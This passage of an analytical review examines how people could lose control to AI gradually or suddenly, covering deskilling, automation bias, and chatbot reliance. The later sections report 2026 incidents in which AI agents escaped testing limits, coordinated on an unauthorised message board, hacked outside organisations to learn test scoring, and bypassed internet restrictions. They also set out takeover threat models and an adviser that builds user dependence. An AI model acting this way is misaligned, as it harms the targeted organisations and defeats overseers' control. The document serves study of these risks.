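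These cases suggest a narrower claim than Duvenaud's, that being needed helps people if they can also withhold what others need from them. A worker who can strike or emigrate has leverage, but an enslaved person who faces death for running away has very little. Pensioners are protected in a different way, by votes, courts and a widespread belief that they deserve support.

AI would take away the leverage people get from their work, but it would not directly abolish votes or courts. No past case shows whether those institutions could survive without that leverage. Even Norway needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders, and every state that has supported pensioners has depended on their working children.

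### When human deliberation looks like a cost

Like citizens, government officials could lose their influence. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes how this could happen to officials around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task as well as people can.

AI systems then decide which problems officials see, and they favour whatever attracts attention, so governments move from one visible emergency to the next. Suppose a ministry has to decide where to build flood defences. Its experts want three months, but an AI system can allocate the money in seconds. The ministry's accounts list the experts' salaries and the delay as costs, but omit one thing the three months produce, a group of people who know how to make such decisions.

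So the ministry bypasses the experts, and some leave. Those who remain are slower and less sure of themselves the next time, which makes bypassing them look even more reasonable. Eventually nobody can challenge the AI system's recommendations, and the values its designers gave it stay in place after public opinion has changed, even though elections have continued throughout.

Sahoo puts the loss of expertise into an equation. Let *C* be the capacity of people in an institution to challenge and change AI decisions, and *D* the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. From one year to the next,

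*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*u*),

where *u* is 1 if people leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegated everything would lose 17 per cent of its capacity each year and have about 6 per cent left after 15 years. As capacity falls, *D* rises, because people who are worse at deciding hand over more decisions.

In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years if losses of capacity are assumed to be slower and 8 to 12 if faster. Formal rights to contest decisions delay this point but do not prevent it. Sahoo presents the result as robust because it holds at every assumed speed, but much of it is guaranteed by the equation, which has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. A real ministry could recruit new experts, though it is hard to know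 whether it would choose to pay for them.

The paper's historical test is also weak. The paper reports that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the financial crisis ended. This might show that emergencies crowd out long-term planning, but it provides little evidence about delegation to AI. The paper also reports that prevention fell from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. That cannot be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is roughly 5 per cent of that.

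The idea about costs does not depend on these numbers. An institution that compares only the speed and price of each decision will undervalue the skill that people keep by making some of those decisions themselves. Sahoo therefore proposes that governments protect the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, and require people to deliberate over certain major decisions even when AI could decide faster. Governments could maintain both measures more easily if their competitors did the same.

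### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In his reading, Kulveit and his co-authors describe feedback that reinforces this loss but none that counteracts it. He says their account shows people only watching the change happen, although real people organise in response.

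English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could grow, partly because it threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. He imagines conflict between people whose income depends on AI firms and people AI has displaced.

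Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp change in society that people bring about because they believe a technological turning point is close. For example, if enough voters expected AI to make them powerless, they might elect a government that stopped AI development, which would prevent the outcome they expected.

He also expects countries to differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls companies. These differences count against the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The loss would not be global if even one large bloc kept people in influential positions and continued to prosper. Competition would have to be strong enough to prevent that. It is strong between two insurers in the same market, weaker between countries that can regulate imports and investment, and perhaps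 strongest between hostile armies.

Jedlička's criticism is more convincing about how people would lose influence than about whether they would. He accepts that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects, and that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order. Strikes also depend on employers needing their workers, and AI threatens that need. The Hollywood writers could halt production because studios still needed their scripts, but an employer loses nothing when people it has already replaced refuse to work. Resistance would therefore be much more effective while AI was still replacing people than afterwards. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

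Kulveit and colleagues do not treat the outcome as inevitable. They propose higher taxes on income from AI, required human oversight of key decisions, limits on the assets AI systems may own, and faster and more representative democratic processes. Mowshowitz supports some of these measures but thinks most would fail under competition. He points out that an overseer who regularly argued with a faster and more capable system would be the main cause of delay and would probably lose the job.

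### Whether owning AI would protect people

Mowshowitz quotes and answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who replied to the paper by asking why people would lose power if they owned the AI systems. Cowen expects ownership to be widely spread and thinks that many competing systems would keep one another in check. Wiblin put a similar argument to Duvenaud, saying that if people own the machines, they receive the profits and become richer and in a sense more powerful than ever.

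In the imaginary country, equal share ownership would solve the problem of income. Profits after tax come to €228 billion, so each resident would receive €22,800 a year, more than twice what the country used to produce per person. Residents would not have to persuade the government to pay them. In most real countries, a minority owns most of the shares, and everyone else would still depend on public payments.

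Duvenaud replies that owners can lose out too. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the best political connections, yet it had little part in the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because shareholders in AI companies, unlike the aristocrats, would own the new source of wealth.

Duvenaud's comparison with kings is closer. Monarchs once held absolute power, but those who remain in Europe are mostly figureheads because other people came to run the state. Many still live in palaces, though, and plenty of people would accept such a fate. Duvenaud admits that he can't show conclusively that people would eventually lose even a small share of the wealth. But he worries that owners who produce nothing and decide nothing depend on others to respect their property.

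Mowshowitz thinks competition would push owners to give up control themselves, because an owner who approves every step earns less than one who tells an AI system to maximise profit and leaves it alone. They would still legally own their companies and could keep earning income from them. Most shareholders today have little idea what their companies are doing, yet they receive dividends. But shareholders rely on auditors, courts and regulators to keep managers honest, and owners would be in a much weaker position if AI systems that nobody could replace did those jobs as well.

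A related proposal would give everyone a loyal AI representative to negotiate, vote and invest for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this themselves, but Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that such representatives would help only a little, because companies and states also pursue goals. His post starts with an illustrative example in which people have 60 per cent of the influence in the world, and companies and states have 20 per cent each.

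Suppose that AI doubles what each person can achieve but quadruples the influence of companies and states, because they can replace slow human staff throughout. People's share of influence then falls from 60 per cent (60 of 100 units) to 43 per cent (120 of 280), even though each person has a perfectly loyal AI representative. With other numbers their share would rise, so the example shows only that loyal AI does not guarantee people a constant share. Kulveit adds that economic remedies do not account for where people's preferences come from. A representative can serve its owner faithfully even if other systems have shaped what the owner wants.

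*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might do better on every count. It could even increase people's effective control by helping them achieve their goals, which would be a gain as long as people could still replace the AI.

Aligned systems could also warn their owners about gradual disempowerment. A warning alone would not help the two insurers, whose managers already know what is happening but can't stop it on their own. AI could help more by negotiating an agreement to keep the clerks and checking that both companies honour it. Governments could use AI in the same way to enforce taxes on firms that move between countries. Such agreements would be easiest to reach while companies and governments still needed people and could not ignore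 their demands.

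## What studies show about people who rely on AI decisions

The arguments from complexity and competition both depend on what people do once AI makes decisions for them. Researchers have tested parts of this by studying whether AI judges open-ended matters better than people, whether people defer to it when they should not, and whether people can still do the work without it. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, programmers and chatbot users, whose decisions leave records.

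### Whether AI judges open-ended matters better

Forecasting is a convenient test of judgment because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, hundreds of entrants predict things like the price of oil or whether a European country will restrict data centres. Those who come closest to the truth for longest score the most points. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In February, Metaculus (2026) had said AI was still behind its professional forecasters and might not overtake them until mid-2027.

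The cup does not prove that AI has now done so, because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and its questions cover only about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an article in the newsletter Telling the Future, compares such wins to exhibition matches. Its author works with a company that competes in the cup. Stronger evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own set of questions.

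People who make decisions also need conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under each option. A minister considering a flood wall wants to know how much damage a flood would do with the wall and without it, but she will only ever see one of the two. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the same institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought that AI still trailed the best human forecasters on these questions.

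Research is even more open-ended, because a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. One question was about the personas that chatbots adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. Both agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other's a 1.

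The agents did all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing servers that kept crashing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the agents lacked judgment. One set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches and settled on one after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on tests too small to be conclusive, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of rethinking them.

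Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. However, an agent running on an OpenAI model failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, so the problem was not limited to Claude. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Their result may not last, given how much AI forecasting improved between February and September.

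The results may differ between the two kinds of task because forecasts are easier to test. A forecasting question has a fixed meaning and a date on which everyone learns the answer, so developers can run their systems on old questions as often as they like and keep the changes that help. They can't do this for a question such as which research programme a country should fund for the next decade. Forecasting is closer to a routine, testable decision than it first appears, and AI's success at it is little evidence of skill at long-term strategy. But it is also unproven that people are better at strategy, since hardly anyone has scored human strategic decisions this carefully.

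### When people follow wrong advice

Even the best system will sometimes be wrong, and somebody has to notice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews more recent evidence from medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The effect may differ in hospitals, because real systems make far fewer errors and no patient's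 treatment depended on these ratings. The results do show that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it.

People who rely on an AI system can also miss what it fails to flag. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so this study too shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

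Training may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the physicians, the suggestions in three cases contained serious errors, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Physicians also make such mistakes when they believe the advice comes from a person. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, it reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount.

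But a hospital that avoided AI for this reason could do more harm than good. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. People also sometimes defer too little. In a trial with 50 physicians and six complex written cases, those who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. This is what we would expect from the earlier calculation with a 95 per cent accurate AI and an 80 per cent accurate doctor, since a better adviser is of little help to someone who can't tell when it is right.

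Sánchez suggests that AI helped more with mammograms because it marked a spot the radiologist could inspect, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, the danger is greatest for decisions that are about as hard to check as to make, which is where premise 4 of the complexity argument holds.

Individual users cannot detect some AI failures. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted software from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers later examined 38,455 stays at one hospital, they found that the software had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could not have worked out these rates from seeing one alert at a time, but the researchers had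 the hospital's records of which patients developed sepsis.

### How chatbot users hand over personal decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful reliance on AI in decisions that can't be checked against hospital records, such as whether to end a relationship. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and Duvenaud is a co-author.

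They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade her that the forest is only degraded scrub, pressure her into putting the economy before wildlife when those are not her priorities, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

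Relying on AI is not in itself disempowerment. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but she can still go where she wants.

A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which they had another Claude model rate from none to severe. They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting sending a message the chatbot had written.

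| What the chatbot could distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the chatbot, in several areas of life | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

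Severe cases were therefore rare, and even the most common kind appeared in only about one conversation in 1,300, or 0.076 per cent. But at 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a cautious assumption for a large chatbot, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential varied by subject, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software.

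In many of the worrying conversations, users had asked for what the AI gave them. Some asked for word-for-word messages to romantic partners, sent them, and came back for more. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition.

Sharma and colleagues also examined user ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that had received a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Ratings were below average where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, often because those users expressed regret. Ratings stayed above average where there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false.

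In the same sample, worrying conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why. Users may have changed how they used Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

The study could understate the problem because it covers single conversations and misses anyone who acted on bad advice and never told the chatbot. It could also overstate the problem, since many conversations with the potential to disempower someone probably did no harm. The researchers compared the AI ratings with human ones on a test set, and over 95 per cent were within one level of each other. This is reassuring about the broad pattern but not about the exact percentages. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently.

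The thumbs-up result matters because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that score answers during Anthropic's training, using 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make such replies much more or less common. This training method did not seem to either increase or correct Claude's tendency to encourage dependence.

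### An adviser that gains influence

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out mathematically what could happen if an adviser benefited from being relied on. He starts with the example of a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows it turn by turn and could not find the route herself. Her goals have not changed, and she was free to ignore the advice on every trip.

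Let *ε* be the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. From one trip to the next,

*ε*(next) = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* measures how strongly the advice builds reliance and *δ* how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − *ε*) means that reliance grows more slowly as less independent behaviour remains. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *η* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.05. A driver who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10 per cent of the time after one trip and 54 per cent after ten, and eventually levels off at 67 per cent. If the assistant then stopped building reliance, it would take about 14 trips for her reliance to halve.

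Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee even if the advice is as bad as possible. Suppose she would always reach work on time without advice, and the worst advice would always make her late. If she follows the advice 54 per cent of the time, she can be sure of arriving on time on only 46 per cent of trips. She may never notice this loss, because the advice has been good so far. The assistant has a power over her that it may never use, like the grid system that could black out a city but never does.

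The adviser in the model earns a reward whenever the user approves of an answer. Building reliance sacrifices some reward early for more later, so it benefits the adviser only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A company that tested the adviser only in short sessions would conclude that it was safe.

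Oberman examines two remedies. An external cap on the adviser's influence limits how much of the guarantee the user can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make the user rely on it. Neither remedy undoes the effects of past advice.

This is a theory without data, and it leaves out a common way of using advice. A driver might infer from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, so the advice would make her more capable. The model also leaves out changes in what she wants and any decline in her ability to navigate. Still, the user ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study make one of the model's assumptions more plausible, since users tended to approve of conversations in which they gave up judgment.

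### Whether people can take the work back

The evidence on lost skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. AI software can mark likely polyps on the screen. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before the software was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after.

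A fall of a fifth within months would be alarming if AI caused it. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The doctors may also have kept their skills but paid less attention when the software was off.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured the share in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they used AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Neither group's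 rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them performed very few examinations in the last period.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a modest drop in detection would fit both results. In Norway, the odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp were 7 per cent lower after AI was introduced than before, with a margin of error from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. In Poland, the odds were 31 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 11 to 47 per cent lower. However, the studies counted different kinds of polyp.

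The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, Sahoo's equation, in which human capacity can never recover, would be too pessimistic for this skill.

AI might help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

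People can also keep a skill but have no time to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output within a year using AI. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI.

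The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers left a written comment on only 21 per cent of pull requests, down from 39, and approved about half without comment.

These percentages don't show that the number of pull requests roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 went without human review and 39 received a written comment. By April 2026 there were about 310, of which roughly 100 went without human review and 65 received a comment. People were therefore examining more code, but the amount no colleague examined had grown about ninefold.

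So far, developers at the company have not reversed a larger share of changes than before, nor have they made unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security holes, breakdowns and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects at 224 organisations and reports that human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for AI-assisted changes than for other changes. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it.

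### What companies and governments have delegated

AI companies are themselves delegating research to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" here includes work that Claude did under human supervision. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have reason to treat the number with caution. The figure is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw, because much AI research is engineering, which their agents did well. The researchers say nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions.

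In the best-known case from government, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI assistant called Diella a minister in September 2025 and announced that it would take charge of public tenders to end corruption in them. Until then, Diella had helped citizens use a government website. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician still legally decides what Diella does and whether it stays. To tell who controls tenders in practice, we would need to know how often officials reject Diella's choices and whether they could still assess the bids without it.

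Less visible arrangements, in which AI only gives advice, may matter more. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that Mantic, a British company that sells AI forecasts, has worked for the British government. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from the best human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and needs ten minutes. At that price, a ministry could order a forecast for every decision it makes, and its officials might then stop checking, like Oberman's driver.

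### From individual reliance to a loss of control by society

In all these cases, people outside the situation could still correct it. The Norwegian researchers took the software away and the doctors carried on without it. Independent researchers found that the sepsis model performed badly. The software company could hire more reviewers or accept slower growth. For a society to lose control, corrections like these would have to fail in many institutions at once and keep failing.

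If many institutions rely on the same few AI systems, they share those systems' blind spots. A single flaw could then simultaneously affect patients at every hospital that uses the flawed system.

Competition could also connect the behaviour of individual chatbot users to gradual disempowerment, though no study has yet observed this. Sharma and colleagues think that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI on its own. If such teams did better than people working without AI, but acted on judgments that were not really their human members' own, important work could drift away from what people value while people were still doing it.

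The studies are also short compared with the process they are meant to explain. The Polish comparison covered six months and the software study covered 28, whereas Sahoo's institutions take 15 to 20 years to reach a point of no return. Nobody knows whether a hospital that had used AI for 20 years could work without it again, because no hospital has used today's systems for that long.

Institutions could start testing whether switching the AI off has become ruinous, as premise 5 of the complexity argument claims. Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors overrule AI and regularly testing how well they perform without it. An electricity company could have its operators run part of the grid by hand for a day each year. These exercises would not show what happens when an AI system works against the people who want to switch it off. The systems in these studies did nothing to keep their position,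 but autonomous agents have already exceeded their instructions in several incidents.

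## How likely sudden and gradual loss of control are

People could lose control suddenly, if AI systems act against their instructions, or gradually, if AI systems follow their instructions and outcompete people. Solving alignment would remove much of the risk of a sudden loss but might not reduce the risk of a gradual one.

### What each route requires

| | Sudden loss | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
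| What AI systems must do | Act against instructions and get past whoever would stop them | Do people's work better or more cheaply |
| What people must do | Give the systems enough access and react too late | Keep choosing AI and fail to agree on limits |
| Speed | Hours to months | Years to decades |
| Visibility | Hidden until late, then obvious | In plain view, with no clear moment of alarm |
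| Last chance to reverse it | Before the systems can keep running without their operators' consent | While people can still do the work and still have leverage |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes five properties that could help an AI system cause serious harm by itself: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence over time, and strategic competence, which includes anticipating how people will respond. A mediocre system that operates a power grid has far more direct influence than one that solves hard mathematical problems but can only print its answers. A system doesn't need all five to be dangerous, since a single action could do lasting damage without any long-term strategy.

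A gradual loss of control requires much less of the AI than a sudden one. The two insurers replaced their clerks with software that only had to be cheaper, and it needed no strategy and no access beyond the claims files.

A takeover would probably stay hidden until it was well advanced, because people would stop a system they caught early. Once it was obvious, nearly everyone would want to resist. In a gradual loss of control, published statistics would show falling wages and shrinking staffs years in advance, but people might disagree about whether anything was wrong. Even if they agreed, competition might stop them from acting.

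The last chance to stop a takeover comes before the AI systems can keep running without their operators' consent. After that, switching off one machine might achieve little if copies were running elsewhere. Gradual disempowerment has no such moment. Reversing it would become harder every year, and nobody could say in which year it had become impossible. The insurers, for example, could easily rehire their clerks after a year but perhaps not after thirty.

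Control can also fail suddenly without a takeover. If a faulty AI system cuts off electricity to a region, telephone networks may fail, leaving repair crews unable to coordinate their work to restore power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how such chains can spread a local failure, but stresses that backup equipment, other suppliers and emergency procedures can break them. Societies have recovered from many blackouts, so the claim that they could not recover from this one would need further argument.

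### What the 2026 incidents establish

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in its August *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked.

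Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, with some break-ins as early as April. People were partly to blame because they had set up the tests incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a harmful software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

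In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, then announced a much wider pause in work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

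These incidents show that AI agents can take harmful action that nobody authorised against real organisations, and that large numbers of them can cooperate in doing so. Both used to be only theoretical possibilities. Trying to do well on a test was apparently enough to lead the agents to do this, so they don't need to be hostile or want power. The July attack also shows that a leading company can take days to notice what its own agents have done.

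The incidents don't show how often such behaviour occurs, because the companies ran an unknown number of tests in which nothing happened. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured a rate, but only in simulation. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards against hacking switched off. Without being asked, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Most users would never use the model without those safeguards, but the comparison doesn't support the hope that newer models will automatically behave better.

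The incidents also don't show a lasting loss of control. OpenAI contained its agents, paused part of its training for two weeks and decided for itself when to resume, so it kept the powers that make up effective control. The July agents also had hacking tasks, which makes their behaviour weaker evidence about an agent that books flights or pays invoices. The incidents provide almost no evidence about gradual loss of control, because the insurers would have dismissed their clerks even if no AI agent had ever broken a rule.

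### How one route can lead to the other

A gradual handover can make a sudden loss of control more likely, because each decision that people delegate gives AI systems more access and leaves fewer people watching. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, almost a third of code changes went without human review by April 2026, and an agent that inserted harmful code into one of them would have been less likely to be caught. Dependence also makes people slower to react. A hospital that could not treat patients without its AI system might ignore the first signs of trouble, because shutting the system down would certainly harm patients and leaving it on might not.

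A sudden attack could speed up a handover. If AI agents attacked a country's banks faster than human defenders could respond, its government might put AI in charge of the defence. It would probably keep that arrangement after the attack, since another could come at any time. People would then have given up a decision they had meant to keep, even though no AI system had seized anything.

An incident can also make people more careful. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until late August, and in September it called for mandatory national safety rules. If this caution lasts, a few alarming but recoverable incidents could lower the risk of both sudden and gradual loss of control. But the caution could fade as soon as a competitor moves ahead, and it is too early to tell which will happen.

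### When a loss of control becomes permanent

Engineers use failure analysis to work out how a machine could break and which safeguards would have to fail first. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki apply this approach to extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. They give no probabilities, but they try to separate claims that people often conflate, so that evidence for one step isn't mistaken for evidence of the whole sequence.

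Their gradual sequence has four stages:

1. People transfer important decisions to AI.
2. They lose meaningful influence over what happens.
3. They lose every realistic means of getting it back.
4. Their disempowerment is then permanent.

Delegation alone is only the first stage of losing control, because people who delegate may keep effective control. Dependence alone isn't enough either, because it may be reversible. Suppose a city has relied on AI to run its power grid for 15 years and no longer has anyone who can run it. Its dependence would be serious but reversible if it could train new operators in three years using old manuals and another city's staff.

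Even a complete loss of influence can be temporary. Norwegians lost most of their say over their government when Germany occupied the country in 1940, and regained it in 1945. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or recover it. People could also have plenty of influence today but be on course to lose it for good.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish. People who had not regained control after 50 years might still do so later, so we would need to know what would prevent them. Lost skills seem a weak explanation, since people can relearn a trade from books and by trial and error. A stronger one would be AI systems that controlled the armed forces and stopped anyone from rebuilding human institutions, though the gradual route would then resemble a takeover. Competition might also make the loss permanent, even if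 no AI system intended that, if every group that went back to human decisions became too poor to defend itself.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a series of barriers against AI that acts contrary to its designers' intentions. Developers try to align the system, test it, limit what it can reach, and follow rules about whether to release it. If these measures fail, people can still intervene, and if intervention fails too, they may be able to recover. In the July attack, alignment and containment failed, but intervention worked, though late, and recovery was never in doubt.

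An off switch works well when the system runs on known computers, but only if people notice the danger in time, know what to switch off, have the authority to do it and can live without the system afterwards. A warning signal that triggers an automatic shutdown can help when people might not notice the danger in time, because nobody has to understand the danger before the system shuts down.

### A worked example

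The gradual sequence can be turned into a calculation, with numbers invented purely for illustration. Suppose that by 2100:

- there is a 60 per cent chance that people hand over most important decisions;
- if they do, there is a 40 per cent chance that they lose meaningful influence;
- if they lose it, there is a 25 per cent chance that they can never get it back.

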